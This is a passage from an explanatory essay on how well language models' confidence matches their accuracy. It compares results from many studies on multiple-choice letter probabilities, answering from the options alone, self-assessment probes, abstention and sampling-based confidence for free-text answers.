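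The model can't have got this result by comparing Mercury with Venus, because it saw only one planet at a time. But "True" and "False" are still a closed answer set, and exactly half of the proposed answers were right, so a program that always gave 50% would be perfectly calibrated too. The largest model did more than that, since its probabilities ranged well above and below 50%. (Kadavath and colleagues went on to use the same format to have models judge their own free-text answers.)

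In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found much poorer judgement. For each model, they kept only the factual questions from MMLU and MedMCQA that it answered correctly under every order of the options. They then turned each option into a separate yes/no question. A model that really knew these answers should accept the right option and reject the others.

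The table shows the results on MMLU without solved examples. The last column follows from the other two if each question has three wrong options.

| Model | Right options accepted | Wrong options rejected | Options accepted per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 70.3% | 52.5% | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 43.7% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% | 2.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 90.7% | 58.8% | 2.1 |
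| ChatGPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6% | 65.9% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% | 1.8 |

Llama 3 70B could pick the right option regardless of the order in which the options were listed, yet it accepted 58% of the wrong options when shown them one at a time. Adding solved examples made little difference. Across both datasets, with and without examples, the models accepted 70% to 98% of the right options and rejected 37% to 80% of the wrong ones.

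### How both results can hold

Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured how often a model says yes to a wrong option, which is different from measuring its calibration. At Llama 3 70B's rates, the model would accept 97 of 100 right options and 58 of 100 wrong ones. With Kadavath and colleagues' mix of one right and one wrong option per question, about 63% of the accepted options would be right. If the model gave the accepted options an average probability of 0.63, it would be calibrated on them while still accepting most of the wrong options.

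The mix of right and wrong options also matters. If the model judges all four options of each question, only about 36% of the options it accepts are right. It accepts an option when "Yes" is more probable than "No", so its confidence in these options, rescaled over the two words, is above 50%. The model is therefore overconfident in them. By the same arithmetic, fewer than half of the accepted options would be right for every model in the table except GPT-4o.

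Going from one wrong option per question to three divides the odds that a proposed answer is right by three. If a probability of 0.70 was perfectly calibrated with one wrong option, answers given that probability would be right only 44% of the time with three. So the good calibration that Kadavath and colleagues found depends on half of the proposed answers being right. A single question gives a model no information about this share, though solved examples can hint at it.

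The errors are more striking because the models had already answered all these questions correctly. But selecting questions this way makes them unsuitable for measuring calibration. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers a confidence of 70%. If a researcher keeps only the questions the model got right, 70 answers remain, all correct, and the model looks underconfident by 30 points.

Another difference is that Kadavath and colleagues' true/false results come from base models, while at least the three ChatGPT models in the table are post-trained. Post-training may have changed how readily the ChatGPT models answer "Yes", but neither study tested this.

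Wang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model may pick the least incorrect option without treating only one as correct. As evidence, they compared the average probability of "Yes" for right options and for the most convincing wrong option. On MMLU, these averages were 16.4% and 16.3% for Llama 3 8B, and 23.6% and 20.3% for Llama 3 70B.

I put less weight on this comparison than on the error rates. The averages cover only the options the model accepted, whether right or wrong. They are also raw probabilities over the full vocabulary, so without the matching figure for "No", an average of 16% for "Yes" could mean near-certainty or a near-tie. The error rates alone show that these models rank options much better than they judge them one at a time.

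Models have similar trouble when the right option is missing. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". This sharply lowered accuracy on MMLU and worsened calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Wang, Zhao and colleagues took questions that each model had answered correctly in every order of the options and replaced the right option with "none of the above". GPT-4o then chose it on 60.3% of the MMLU questions, and Llama 3 70B on 22.6%.

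### Options without a question

If a model can often find the right option without seeing the question, a correct letter is weaker evidence that it knows the answer. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (*Artifacts or Abduction*, 2024) gave four open-weight models only the lettered options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag (where the model chooses how a passage continues). The prompts included solved examples, which also left out the questions. The baseline was to always pick the letter that is most often right.

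The models beat this baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. Llama 2 70B answered 58.5% of HellaSwag questions correctly, 33 percentage points above the baseline. HellaSwag is easy to exploit because people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the style can reveal which ending is right.

Memorized answers don't seem to explain the result. Balepur and colleagues showed models the question but left all four options blank, and no model did well, as one that remembered the correct letter could have. They also removed the question and had the models judge each option on its own. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have got some of their information from how the options relate to one another.

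A model could use that information to guess the missing question. Given our four planets, it might guess that the question asks for the largest one and choose Jupiter. Balepur and colleagues had Llama 2 write a question to fit the options from ARC and then answer it. In 43 cases they examined, the model wrote an answerable question and chose the right option, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. When it chose a wrong option, none of its questions matched the original.

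Newer models can also score well above chance when they see only the answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found this for all 12 models they tested in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. GPT-5, for example, got 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. Writing out their reasoning first significantly improved the models' accuracy in 25 of 36 cases when they saw the whole question, but in only 15 of 36 when they saw just the options.

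In their written reasoning, the models sometimes chose an option for a superficial reason, such as 1.5 being the "messiest" number on the list. More often they recalled facts about the options, ruled some out or guessed what the question was. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose a wrong option. Models may therefore be using a good deal of real knowledge when they answer correctly from the options alone.

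New tests haven't removed the problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 61% accuracy from the options alone on a copy of MMLU with questions and options written by a language model. On MMMU Pro, a test about images with ten options per question, accuracy was 51% without the image or the question. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest of twelve current models reconstructed about a quarter of hidden medical questions from their four options. Models that were better at this also scored higher on the ordinary test, though easy questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

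No one seems to have published a measurement of calibration with the question removed. Balepur and colleagues used the letters that models wrote, not their probabilities, and left confidence and calibration to future work. The experiment would be informative and need few resources. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 55% when the question is removed, its average confidence should also fall to 55% if it is calibrated. If its confidence stayed near 90%, that confidence would depend more on the layout than on the information in the prompt.

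The theory of pretraining doesn't settle whether a model would be calibrated when shown the options without the question. It predicts calibration on the kinds of text that are common in training, and lists of options without questions are presumably rare. But if a model were calibrated on them, its confidence would be accurate for questions it hadn't been shown, so calibration alone wouldn't be evidence that it knew the answers.

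*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* points out that success without the question doesn't prove that a model relies on the same cues when it sees the question. These cues are most likely to matter when the model doesn't know the answer. Suppose it knows 60 of 100 answers and can use cues in the options to get 40% of the rest right instead of 25%. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, and it stays calibrated if it gives those guesses a confidence of 0.40. The rise in confidence from 0.25 to 0.40 would then come from how people write options.

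### Predicting success before answering

A model that can assess its own knowledge should be able to tell from a question alone whether it can answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate the probability that they know the answer, which they call P(IK), for "I know". The models make this estimate without a list of options or a proposed answer.

The model answered each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, 30 times, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities. If 20 of the answers were right, the researchers added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training data. They added an output to the network that gives one number at the end of the question, then trained the whole network on these labels with log loss. In this example, the loss is lowest when the number is 20/30, or 0.67.

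On new trivia questions, the largest model's estimates were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The calibration is not surprising, since training rewarded it on questions of the same kind. Other tasks are a harder test. The table gives the AUROC after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
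| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (filling in a missing word) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia alone, the model could partly separate the problems it would solve on other tasks from those it wouldn't, but its calibration on those tasks was often poor. On arithmetic, for example, its AUROC was higher than on trivia, but its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on all four tasks. It was mostly underconfident, and on LAMBADA it gave every problem a low estimate.

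P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the estimate was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had included no such articles.

A high P(IK) doesn't always mean the model knows something. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100. A program that picked a number at random would be right about three quarters of the time, so its correct P(IK) would be about 0.75.

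The larger problem is that a model could get a good AUROC by learning which questions are hard for everyone, without access to its own memory.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

To separate these explanations, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture. They pretrained A on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and B on one copy of that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict its own success on TriviaQA.

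A and B got many of the same questions right, so the useful cases are those where only one succeeded.

| Which model answered correctly | Mean P(IK) given by A | Mean P(IK) given by B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A (650 questions) | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B (826 questions) | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher average P(IK) estimates to the questions it could answer itself. If P(IK) reflected only general difficulty, both models should have given higher estimates to the same group of questions. So P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but the differences are only 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points. A perfect predictor would have given averages close to 1 for one group and 0 for the other.

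Even these differences don't have to come from introspection. Model A was trained on labels of its own successes, so it may have learned which topics it tends to get right, as an outside observer could. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained each model on the other's labels. The two models predicted A's successes about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.8633 for A and 0.8631 for B, but B predicted its own successes better than A did, with 0.8717 against 0.8460.

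Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that these results are mixed. B might have an advantage on its own labels because it has access to its own memory, or because it is the better predictor in general. If both effects exist and are additive, each adds about 0.013 to AUROC, so the benefit of a model predicting itself would be real but tiny.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found even less self-knowledge in larger models. The paper trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's successes on MMLU. When the models saw the question but not the answer, they predicted Qwen's successes about equally well, and the same was true of Llama's.

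Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The three models they studied, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A signal that predicts Llama's success therefore also predicts Qwen's fairly well.

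Researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict from the question whether a given model would answer correctly. Over all questions, probes that read the model's own activity usually predicted this no better than probes that read another model's. On factual questions where the two models' results differed, the model's own probe did better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%, but it had no advantage in maths.

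The 5% may overstate the benefit. A probe on Llama's activity may have learned to predict that Qwen will succeed whenever Llama seems to recall the answer. This works when the two models agree, but on questions that only one of them got right, it tends to predict the wrong outcome for Qwen, so the probe does worse than if it only lacked information about Qwen. Still, if both probes detected only the difficulty of the question, neither should have had a consistent advantage. Most plausibly, a model's activity holds some information about whether it can recall a particular fact, but most of what predicts success can be detected from outside the model.

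All these predictors needed extra training on questions with known results, whereas letter probabilities come straight from the model. So even if a trained probe can detect self-knowledge in a network, the letter probabilities may not reflect it.

### Whether confidence affects what the model does

Another test of self-knowledge is whether a model, when allowed to decline to answer, does so when its confidence is low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers took difficult factual questions from SimpleQA and added three wrong options to each. In the first round, the models had to choose one of four numbered options, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen number. The models were overconfident, so the researchers adjusted these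 probabilities by temperature scaling, with temperatures of 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek.

In the second round, the models could choose a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o had answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round. Now it got 30.0% right, got 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. When its first-round confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

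Kumaran and colleagues checked whether other factors could explain this, including how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with shuffled options, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and the question's topic and wording. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these, which is good evidence that the decision to abstain depends on more than general difficulty. But confidence alone leaves much of the decision unexplained. It scored 0.106 on a scale where 0 means no better than always predicting the average abstention rate and 1 means a perfect fit.

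Abstaining also reduced errors only modestly. GPT-4o was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer. If it was equally accurate on those questions in the first round, it had also been right on about 60% of the questions it later abstained on, so it gave up many correct answers. The prompt may be partly responsible. It warned that some questions might have no correct option and told the model to abstain if it didn't see a clearly correct one, which makes abstaining closer to "none of the above" than to "I don't know".

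To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted its average activity on 25 low-confidence questions from its average activity on 25 high-confidence ones, then shifted its activity along the resulting direction while it answered other questions. The model abstained on about 28% of questions with no shift, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

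This shows that the direction controls abstention, but it's less clear that it represents the model's confidence in its knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the difference between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstention option. The direction may therefore partly represent a preference for answering over abstaining, whatever the reason.

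The same problem affects the estimate that 67% of the effect came from probability moving between the abstention option and the real ones. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so moving probability away from abstention is almost the same as abstaining less. Whether Gemma abstained seems to have been only weakly linked to whether it knew the answer, since it got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered a third of the questions and 53.7% when it answered nearly all of them.

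In a final experiment, the prompt instructed the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. They abstained more as the threshold rose, and first-round confidence still predicted which questions they answered. But they didn't follow the instruction exactly. When its confidence was 80%, GPT-4o should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%.

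Besides the letter-style probability, a model's verbal confidence also predicted abstention. The researchers had each model rate its first-round answer in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and these ratings improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. Yet GPT-4o's ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.546, compared with 0.746 for its option probabilities. (The option probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on the separate questions used to set the temperature, a surprisingly large difference.) A model's decision to abstain can thus depend on a self-assessment that barely predicts whether its answer is right.

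Kumaran and colleagues also looked for the point at which confidence appears. A probe of Gemma's activity just before it answered, after the question and all the options, explained 58% of the variation in its option confidence. A probe of its activity at the end of the question, before the options, explained none of that variation.

The options suggest why. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the choices were Linus Pauling, Michio Sugeno (misprinted as "Michael"), Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". A model that has never heard of the award can still rule out "Golden Gate", because it is a bridge. How confident the model should be in its choice depends on the other options, which it can't know from the question alone.

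A probe trained on about 2,000 questions might have missed a weak signal, and the P(IK) results show that it is possible to predict fairly well from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. But P(IK) had to be trained to make that prediction. In Gemma, the confidence that researchers read from the option numbers seems to form only once the model has options to compare.

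## The same questions asked with and without options

To see what a list of options contributes, researchers can ask the same questions twice, once with the list and once without it. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, did this with nine models and three sets of factual questions. One set was SimpleQA, whose 4,326 short questions are hard for language models. In the version with options, three generated wrong answers (distractors) stood beside the right one. These are the results for GPT-4o:

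| | Without options | With four options |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 35% | 73% |
| ECE | 0.450 | 0.037 |

The largest relative gain in accuracy in the study was 460%. That model got 5.6 times as many answers right with the options as without them, so it can't have got more than 18% right without them.

Blind guessing explains only part of GPT-4o's improvement. Answering 35% of the questions correctly and guessing on the rest would have produced a score of about 51%. Some of the remaining improvement probably comes from partial knowledge, and some may come from wrong options that are easy to rule out. A list of options can also leave out the wrong answer the model would have given. In one of Chhikara's examples, a model without options answers with 93% confidence that Geoffrey Hinton received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The winner was Michio Sugeno. Kumaran and colleagues' list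 for the same question didn't include Hinton, so a model choosing from it couldn't make that mistake.

### Accuracy rose to meet the confidence

The models wrote their confidence as a percentage, so this is stated confidence, not the probability they assigned to a letter. Average confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than the ECE, so GPT-4o's average confidence was at most 35 + 45 = 80% without options and between 69% and 77% with them.

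If GPT-4o was overconfident at every confidence level without options, its average confidence was the full 80%, because no underconfidence offset the overconfidence. In that case, its average confidence fell by 3 to 11 points when the options were added, while its accuracy rose by 38 points. The ECE would then have dropped mainly because the questions became easier.

This inference from summary figures assumes that accuracy and ECE cover the same answers, but a model can decline an open question. If GPT-4o had declined 10% of the open questions, and these counted as wrong in the accuracy but were left out of the ECE, it would have been right on 39% of the answers it gave. Its average confidence could then be at most 84%, and the fall in confidence could be a little larger.

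Other evidence also suggests that stated confidence responds weakly to difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to reason briefly, answer and give probabilities. GPT-4o's results on four tests with fixed answers were:

| Test | Possible answers | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school admission test, logic | 5 | 36.1% | 85.6% |
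| True/false trivia | 2 | 85.3% | 93.3% |
| College admission test, reading | 4 | 93.1% | 79.4% |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 4 | 96.9% | 92.0% |

GPT-4o was about as overconfident on the logic questions as on SimpleQA without options, although it could see all five answers. On the reading questions it was underconfident by 14 points. Seeing a list clearly doesn't calibrate its stated confidence. The small ECE on SimpleQA with options may owe something to luck, since an accuracy of 73% isn't far below the range where GPT-4o's stated confidence usually sits. (Only 86 logic questions remained after Michael and colleagues dropped those that some model hadn't answered in a usable form, but a gap of 50 points is far too large to be noise.)

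The tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built one in which only the difficulty changes. A model guesses the age at which an American of a given sex, who has already reached a given age, will die. It then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability. When the range widened from 1 year to 20, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, from 9.6% to 92.0%, but average confidence rose by only 46, from 34.2% to 80.5%.

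The models differed a lot on this test. GPT-4o's overconfidence grew by about 0.6 points for every point of added difficulty, so its confidence adjusted for roughly 40% of the added difficulty. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence grew by almost exactly 1 point, which means its confidence hardly changed. The average for the five reasoning models was just 0.17 points, though some of them had probably memorized the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of memorization in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overconfidence still grew with difficulty among the answers without such signs.

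If GPT-4o's confidence changes 40% as much as difficulty does, it should have risen by about 15 points when adding answer options made SimpleQA easier, but it apparently fell. Perhaps seeing plausible alternatives lowers the model's confidence even while it raises accuracy.

### What this implies for letter probabilities

Chhikara measured stated confidence, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o's letter probabilities would be calibrated on SimpleQA. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o SimpleQA questions with three wrong options and found its option probabilities so overconfident that calibrating them required a temperature of 4.1. The two studies used different distractors and prompts, but stated confidence and option probabilities can evidently differ on very similar questions.

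Michael and colleagues compared rescaled letter probabilities with stated confidences for GPT-4o and two post-trained Llama 3.1 models. The letter probabilities tended to be higher, and their ECE was similar or slightly worse. As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison puts the letter probabilities at a disadvantage because each model had already written out its reasoning, often including its choice. By that point, the letter's probability mostly reflects what the model has just written.

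Base models may behave quite differently from GPT-4o. When *Mind the Gap* put the options before the question, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B became 16 points less accurate, and its letter probabilities fell by almost as much. The arithmetic for GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to base models, whose calibration on lettered questions doesn't depend on accuracy happening to be close to a fixed level of confidence.

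### How much easier a list makes the question

If a model is equally confident with and without options, it will look better calibrated in the format where its accuracy is closer to its confidence, whichever calibration measure is used. Several studies from 2026 measured how accuracy differs between the two formats, but they did not measure confidence.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 calculation problems with four options each. The models chose a letter in one condition and, in the other, had to write a program that computed the answer without seeing the options. The last column counts any result within 20% of the reference value.

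| Model | Chose the right letter | Corrected for guessing | Computed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% |

The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly among the four options. If it knows a share *k*, its expected accuracy is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so

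$$k = \frac{p - 0.25}{0.75}$$

Across six models, accuracy with options was still 20 to 39 points higher after this correction. Some of the gap came from errors in the answer key. A model can choose the keyed option even when the key is wrong, but without options it's unlikely to compute the same wrong number. When Ran and colleagues removed the faulty problems, the gap shrank to between 12 and 27 points. The extra task of writing a working program probably also inflates the gap for the weakest models.

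The models' written replies show one way the options help. Sometimes a model computed a wrong value, noted that it wasn't on the list, and chose the nearest option. If that option was right, the letter counted as correct. A calibrated letter probability includes the chance of reaching the right letter this way, so it overstates the chance that the calculation was right. For GPT-5.5, an average letter confidence of 80% would match its accuracy with options but would be 27 points too high for the answers it computed.

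The gap was smaller for news questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave six chatbots 150 questions from a single day, first with five options and then with none. Without options, accuracy fell by about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4, 15 for GPT-5 and 22 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers think the stronger models usually retrieved enough detail to answer without a list, while GPT-4o mini relied more on ruling options out.

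Options don't always help. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), accuracy across five models was 9.2 points higher with options on MMLU, but only 1 point higher on a ten-question test of facts about AI, a difference well within chance. On BBQ, a test for social bias, 99.2% of open answers were acceptable, compared with 94.3% of lettered ones. Another model marked the open answers, so some of these differences could come from the marking.

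*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six clinical cases, with and without answer options, keeping the patient, image and question the same. In 16 of 42 comparisons, the model passed in one format and failed in the other. Ten of these passes were in free text and six were with options. Six of the ten came from one case, about a degenerative condition of the neck, which all seven models passed in free text but only one passed with options. In the other five cases, four models' answers passed only in free text and six passed only with options. Six cases are far too few to show which format is harder, but the results do show that a model can answer a question correctly in one format and fail it in the other.

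### Good calibration in both formats

Models can stay calibrated when the options are removed. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* asked 30 open-weight models 419 general-knowledge questions, such as which band Paul McCartney belonged to, both with four options and without any. The models had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and half were base models. Two people marked the open-ended answers, and a third settled disagreements.

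With options, every model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.1 or less on at least one measure of uncertainty. The models were also well calibrated on the same questions without options. Post-training made calibration worse with options, but seems to have improved it without them for some measures.

The prompts probably helped. Each contained two solved examples, and the open version ended with an opening brace so that the next token would belong to the answer. This fixed the form of the reply, much as He and colleagues' opening bracket did for letters. The questions also had short answers with few alternative wordings.

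This result calls for caution, partly because the researchers computed many measures for each model, and the best of many will look good partly by chance. Also, most of the measures were entropies, which describe how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens. An entropy can be a warning sign, but an entropy of 0.2 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right. Still, most models were less accurate without options, so any model that was well calibrated in both formats must also have been less confident without them. GPT-4o's stated confidence apparently didn't fall with its accuracy.

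### The same answer after a different prompt

The probability a model assigns to a free-text answer depends heavily on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five post-trained models answer questions from four datasets, giving 20 model-dataset combinations. Each model gave a short answer and stated its confidence. The researchers then fed the same answer back to the model after various prompts and computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The answers and their grades stayed the same, so any difference in probability came from the prompt.

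The guesses had an average score of 0.149 after the bare question and the word "Answer:", and 0.732 after the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability. The order of the scores changed too, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of the improvement came from telling the model to give only a short guess. Without that instruction, a chatbot might well begin with a full sentence, so a short answer can get a low probability even when the chatbot would rarely give a different answer.

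The average ECE was almost the same after both prompts, at 0.309 and 0.308, even though the scores were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. For a given model and dataset, switching prompts changed the ECE by 0.287 on average.

Lettered questions were more stable. When Kim and Kang showed the options and asked for a letter, switching prompts changed the ECE by only 0.071 on average, and by 0.027 if Qwen3.5 9B is left out. (Its ECE on the science questions moved by 0.343.)

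Comparing 0.287 with 0.071 exaggerates the benefit of the letters, though. Both lettered prompts told the model to give only a letter, or a letter and a probability, whereas the bare open question gave no instruction about form. When an open prompt asked for just a short guess, the change in ECE was 0.113. The two averages also cover different datasets. Letters probably make confidence less sensitive to the prompt, but a clear instruction about the form of the reply has much of the same effect.

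### Turning an open answer into a two-option question

Another approach is to let the model answer freely and then ask it whether the answer is right. In the planet question, the model might write "Mercury", which then becomes the proposed answer in a true/false question like the earlier one about Venus. The probability the model assigns to "True" is called P(True). This works for answers of any length, and because the model now chooses between lettered options, different wordings of the same answer no longer compete for probability.

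Kadavath and colleagues used this method on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, maths word problems and programming tasks, with each answer sampled from the model itself. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, although the same models had judged other people's answers well in this format. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size.

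The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, probably because they give the model some idea of what share of proposed answers are right. Here that share is the model's accuracy on the task, which might be 80% for trivia and 20% for programming. The model could then correct its overall level of confidence by shifting the logit of "True" by the same amount on every question. This would improve the ECE but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order of the answers would stay the same.

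Models of every size were also better at sorting right from wrong answers when a smaller model had written them than when the answers were their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between true and false, or that the model may be overconfident about them. The difficulty isn't surprising, since a model that answered wrongly because it lacked some knowledge still lacks it when checking the answer.

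### Overconfidence in a model's own responses

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested the overconfidence explanation on six post-trained models. The researchers placed an answer either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had written it, or in the user's part. They measured confidence with P(True), a stated percentage and a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". They ran the test on MMLU with its options and on an open version without them. The table shows how many percentage points higher average confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

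| Measure of confidence | MMLU with options | MMLU without options |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.5 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 16.5 |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 | 19.6 |

Calibration was worse for answers presented as the model's own, both with and without options, so the list of options isn't the cause. The effect was smaller without options, especially for P(True). GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency on MMLU, with increases of 7.6 points for P(True) and 11.2 points for the stated percentage.

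For the lettered questions, the model's "own" answer means one placed in the assistant's reply. The researchers put each of the four options there in turn, including options the model would never have chosen. The comparison therefore measures the effect of where an answer appears more than the effect of having produced it. In the percentage prompts, the wording also changed from "the answer" to "your answer".

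The confidences were also inconsistent. They should have summed to 100% over the four options, but they summed to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's answers, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Base models did much better on P(True). The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.021, compared with 0.655 for the post-trained version in its chat template. Only a quarter of the answers were right, so if the post-trained model was overconfident throughout, it gave "True" an average probability of about 90%.

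Kim and Kang found a weaker preference when nothing in the prompt indicated who had written an answer. On questions that a model had got wrong, it stated 4.4 points more confidence in its own wrong answer than in another model's wrong answer, and about the same confidence in its own wrong answer as in the right one. Across all questions, models stated only 5.6 points more confidence in the right answer than in a plausible wrong one. They stated less confidence in the right answer in 22% of the pairs, and equal confidence in 46%. Spelling also affected confidence. On trivia questions, models stated 11.4 points more confidence in the dataset's standard form of an answer than in another accepted form.

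### Showing the model its other answers

Kadavath and colleagues improved P(True) by giving the model several answers to compare. They sampled five answers to a question, listed all five in the prompt and asked whether a particular one was true. For the planet question, the list might be Mercury, Venus, Mercury, Mercury and Mars. Performance rose significantly on all the short-answer tasks, but less on programming and word problems, where the answers are long.

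The five samples put a list of options back into the prompt, but the model wrote the list, and it may not contain the right answer. If all five samples are the same mistake, comparing them can only make the mistake look more plausible. The list also shows how often each answer came up, and if three of the five are Mercury, that repetition is itself evidence for Mercury. Kadavath and colleagues didn't separate the benefit of seeing alternatives from the benefit of seeing repeats. Researchers can also use the repeats directly by counting how many samples agree, without asking the model to judge anything.

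## Calibration of free-text answers measured by repeated sampling

If a model answers the planet question 50 times in its own words and 35 of the answers are Mercury, that 70% share can serve as its confidence. This method doesn't need a list of options, and the model doesn't have to judge its own answer. The share, called sampled-answer confidence here, is the closest free-text counterpart to a letter's probability, because if a researcher sampled the token after "Answer:" thousands of times, "A" would come up about as often as its probability implies. In free text, though, someone has to decide which answers count as the same.

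### The probability of a string

Suppose a model's possible replies to "What is the capital of France?" have these invented probabilities:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.25 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.15 |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.10 |
| All other wordings that mean Paris | 0.35 |
| Everything else | 0.15 |

No single string has a probability above 0.25, but the model gives an answer that means Paris 85% of the time. If the model is right on 85% of such questions, a researcher who used the probability of the string "Paris" would find it underconfident by 60 points.

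Longer replies make the problem worse, because the probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities. When Müller and colleagues had models write long answers, the average length ranged from 286 to 2,403 tokens, depending on the dataset. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a reply of 286 tokens has a probability of about 0.06, and one of 2,403 tokens has a probability of about 3 in 100 billion. One measure they tried checks whether each token's likely alternatives would change the meaning, then multiplies the tokens' confidences together. It still fell towards zero for both right and wrong answers.

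Averaging the token probabilities removes most of the effect of length, but the average isn't the chance of being right either. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three sets of maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 35% of the GSMHard problems, and the average probability of its final-answer tokens had an ECE of 0.622. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was 97%. The written reasoning had already determined the answer, so the tokens were easy to predict even when the reasoning was wrong.

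Averaging over the whole response gave a lower ECE than averaging over the final answer in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, whole-response averaging gave an ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K, where the model was right 82% of the time, but 0.457 on GSMHard. Its average confidence must have been between 77% and 88% on GSM8K, and it was 81% on GSMHard if the model was overconfident throughout. Average confidence may therefore have been nearly the same on both datasets, although accuracy was 47 points lower on GSMHard. If so, the low ECE on GSM8K would be partly a coincidence.

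### From samples to a confidence

Sampling gets around both problems in three steps:

1. Sample the model's answer many times at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged.
2. Group the answers by meaning.
3. Take the meaning of the largest group as the model's answer, and that group's share of the samples as its confidence.

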